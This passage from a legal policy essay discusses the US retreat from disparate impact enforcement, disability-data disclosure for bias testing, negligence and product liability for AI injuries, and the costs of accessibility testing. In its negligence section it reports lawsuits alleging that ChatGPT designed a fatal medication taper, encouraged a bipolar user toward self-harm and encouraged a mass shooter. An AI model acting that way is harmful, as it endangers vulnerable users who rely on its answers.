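- **Employment:** The EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases about a month after the executive order, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). In October 2026 it sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.
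- **Federally funded programmes:** In December 2025 the Justice Department (2025) stopped enforcing disparate impact on race against organisations it funds. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), as did the health department, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).
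- **Credit:** A rule that removes disparate impact from credit regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Fair housing groups and SolasAI, which sells software for testing algorithms for bias, had already sued to overturn it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).
- **Consumer protection:** The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

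The statutes have not changed. Epstein Becker Green points out that the legal opinion binds only the EEOC, and that workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court. New York and New Jersey expanded their own rules in December 2025. The retreat matters more in schools and hospitals, because only the agencies can enforce the federal rule there. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over unintended racial effects in federally funded programmes.

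Disability law is better protected because the ADA's own text bans criteria that screen out disabled people, so an agency cannot remove the ban by changing its regulations. But the ADA's business necessity defence uses almost the same words as Title VII's. If courts accept the Office of Legal Counsel's lenient version of that test, employers will ask for it in disability cases too. Section 504 is less secure, since the Supreme Court only assumed in *Choate* that it covered some unintended harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a law review article, suggests state laws to preserve the protections disparate impact theory gives disabled people, in case federal reform does not come.

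The government has narrowed its reading of disability law in another way. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that neither section 504 nor Title II requires states to provide services in the most integrated setting, which means in the community where possible rather than in institutions. This put the government on the same side as the states suing it, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026). In August the government and the states proposed a settlement. Under its terms, according to DREDF's *Joint Statement on Resolution* (2026), in which disability rights organisations condemned the deal, a court would strike out the integration rules in the health department's 2024 section 504 regulation but leave the rest in place.

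A federal anticipatory duty covering race and sex therefore has little chance under the present administration, and the Supreme Court could limit what later administrations may do. A duty limited to disability would be much safer legally, and states can still go further.

### Would people hand over the data?

Subgroup testing often depends on people disclosing that they are disabled, and they have good reasons not to. A disabled applicant who knew of Kamruzzaman and Kim's results would be tempted to answer "no" to the disability question, and the employer would then count some disabled applicants as non-disabled.

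When some applicants conceal a disability, the employer's comparison of rejection rates may be distorted less than one would expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 applicants are disabled and only 30 say so. The tool rejects 80% of disabled applicants and 60% of the others. If those 30 are typical, the employer will see rejection rates of 80% and about 61%, because the 70 who did not disclose barely change the average for the larger group. But with only 30 people, the margin of error on the 80% is about 14 percentage points, compared with 8 if all 100 had disclosed. Concealment therefore mainly makes the employer's estimate less precise, unless the people who disclose differ from those who do not.

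Much of the testing does not need users' data. A council can pay 60 people with impaired speech to try its voice agent without asking any caller about their health. Binns and Kirkham similarly point out that methods that use disability data only while building a model need it from a sample of people, not from every user. Data protection law also prevents an organisation that collects disability data to look for errors from then using it for advertising.

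The objection is therefore weak for systems that recognise speech, faces or wheelchairs, but more serious for systems that make decisions about people. Volunteers with invented CVs may not reveal how a tool treats real applicants, and someone with a rare condition may be easy to identify even in anonymous data. A regulator also needs figures from many employers to see a pattern, and the United States may soon collect fewer of these figures. In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to report the make-up of their workforces every year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover race and sex but not disability, so disabled people already lack this kind of data.

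### Does negligence fit AI injuries better?

Bad advice from a chatbot can kill, which is a more serious harm than a step keeping a wheelchair user out of a shop. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. In July, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three more lawsuits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

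Negligence seems the obvious law to apply to such cases, and it recognised disabled people as a foreseeable class long before the anticipatory duty existed. In 1964 the House of Lords considered a claim by John Haley, a blind man who had tripped over a long-handled hammer that an electricity board's workmen had laid across a London pavement to guard a trench. The hammer was enough to warn sighted people. The court held that the board should have foreseen blind pedestrians, since about one person in 500 was blind, and should have put up a barrier that protected them too. This duty did not depend on the board knowing that Haley himself would walk past.

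The same distinction between a class and an individual may matter in the AI cases. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. That defence concerns one man's intentions, and it would be weaker in the epilepsy case because a developer can foresee that some users have epilepsy and will ask about their medication. The claimants would still have to prove that the company was careless and that the advice caused the death.

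But negligence has a gap too, as *Abrahart* shows. Natasha Abrahart's father also argued that the university had failed to take reasonable care for her wellbeing and safety. The county court judge treated this as a complaint that the university had failed to prevent harm it did not cause. English law generally imposes no liability for that, with exceptions for people under someone else's control, such as prisoners, and for organisations that take on responsibility for someone's safety. The judge thought that neither exception applied, and that offering welfare services did not amount to taking on that responsibility. He also thought it would be unfair to create a new duty when the Equality Act already provided a remedy. If there had been a duty, he would have found a breach for the same reasons as under the Act. The High Court left open whether there was a duty.

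Burin and Atrey think the judge's finding is vulnerable because the line between causing harm and failing to prevent it is unstable. He relied on a 2018 Supreme Court case in which police tried to arrest a suspect in a busy street, and the suspect knocked over a passer-by while trying to escape. The Supreme Court held that the officers had created the danger, while the court below had thought they merely failed to prevent an injury. AI companies and claimants are likely to have the same argument. A company can say that it only failed to stop a person in crisis from harming themselves, and the claimant can answer that the chatbot's replies were the company's own product.

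Product liability avoids some of this. In Britain and the EU, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, much as a British disability claimant suggests an adjustment. Software has not always counted as a product, but it does under the EU's revised rules.

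Negligence and product liability are therefore the better routes to compensation for injury. An anticipatory duty could support them by requiring tests that show what a developer should have foreseen, but it should not replace them. Negligence and product liability do not, however, help a caller whose bank's AI assistant cannot understand him, because being unable to check a balance is not an injury.

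Relying on them alone could also increase exclusion. A developer worried about lawsuits could most cheaply protect itself by refusing to serve anyone who mentioned bipolar disorder, whereas discrimination law would push it to make the chatbot safe for people with the condition. A developer subject to both would have to look for a middle course, such as referring a user in crisis to a person while still helping them with a tax return.

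### Who would pay?

When the Department of Health and Human Services postponed its web accessibility rule, it stressed that the organisations it funds range from large hospital systems to small local clinics. A fixed technical standard requires much the same of both, so extra time is one of the few concessions a regulator can offer. The British reasonableness test can require less of a small clinic from the start.

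Transferring failed calls costs a small organisation less than a large one, but testing costs both the same. With the same invented costs and failure rates as the council's, a clinic's voice agent that answers 2,000 calls a year would save £9,000 a year. It would fail on 107 calls, and transferring the 80 or so that it detects would cost about £400, which the clinic could easily afford. A test by 60 people with impaired speech would cost £8,000, almost the whole saving, and no court should expect the clinic to pay for that. A developer with 50 customers could run the test for £160 per customer, so the objection is strong only if the law puts the whole duty on deployers.

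Firms might also withdraw a service instead of adapting it. In 2016, after deaf people complained, the Justice Department found that free lectures the University of California, Berkeley, had put online were not accessible, partly because many lacked proper captions. The university responded in 2017 by removing more than 20,000 recordings from public view. The undue burden defence did not prevent this. In 2022 the university agreed to make most of its existing online content accessible. A free AI tool with no income to pay for changes might also be withdrawn, so a regulator would do better to give its maker time and a short list of priorities than to threaten penalties at once.

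Withdrawal can also be the right result. HireVue, which sells video interview software, once said that facial movements could account for 29% of a candidate's score. Binns and Kirkham note that the company dropped the feature after an outside audit. This can only have helped candidates whose disability affects their facial expressions.

Where AI replaces staff, as the council's voice agent does, it usually saves enough money to make withdrawal unlikely. If the council did withdraw the agent, it would have to put people back on the phones, which many callers with impaired speech would prefer.
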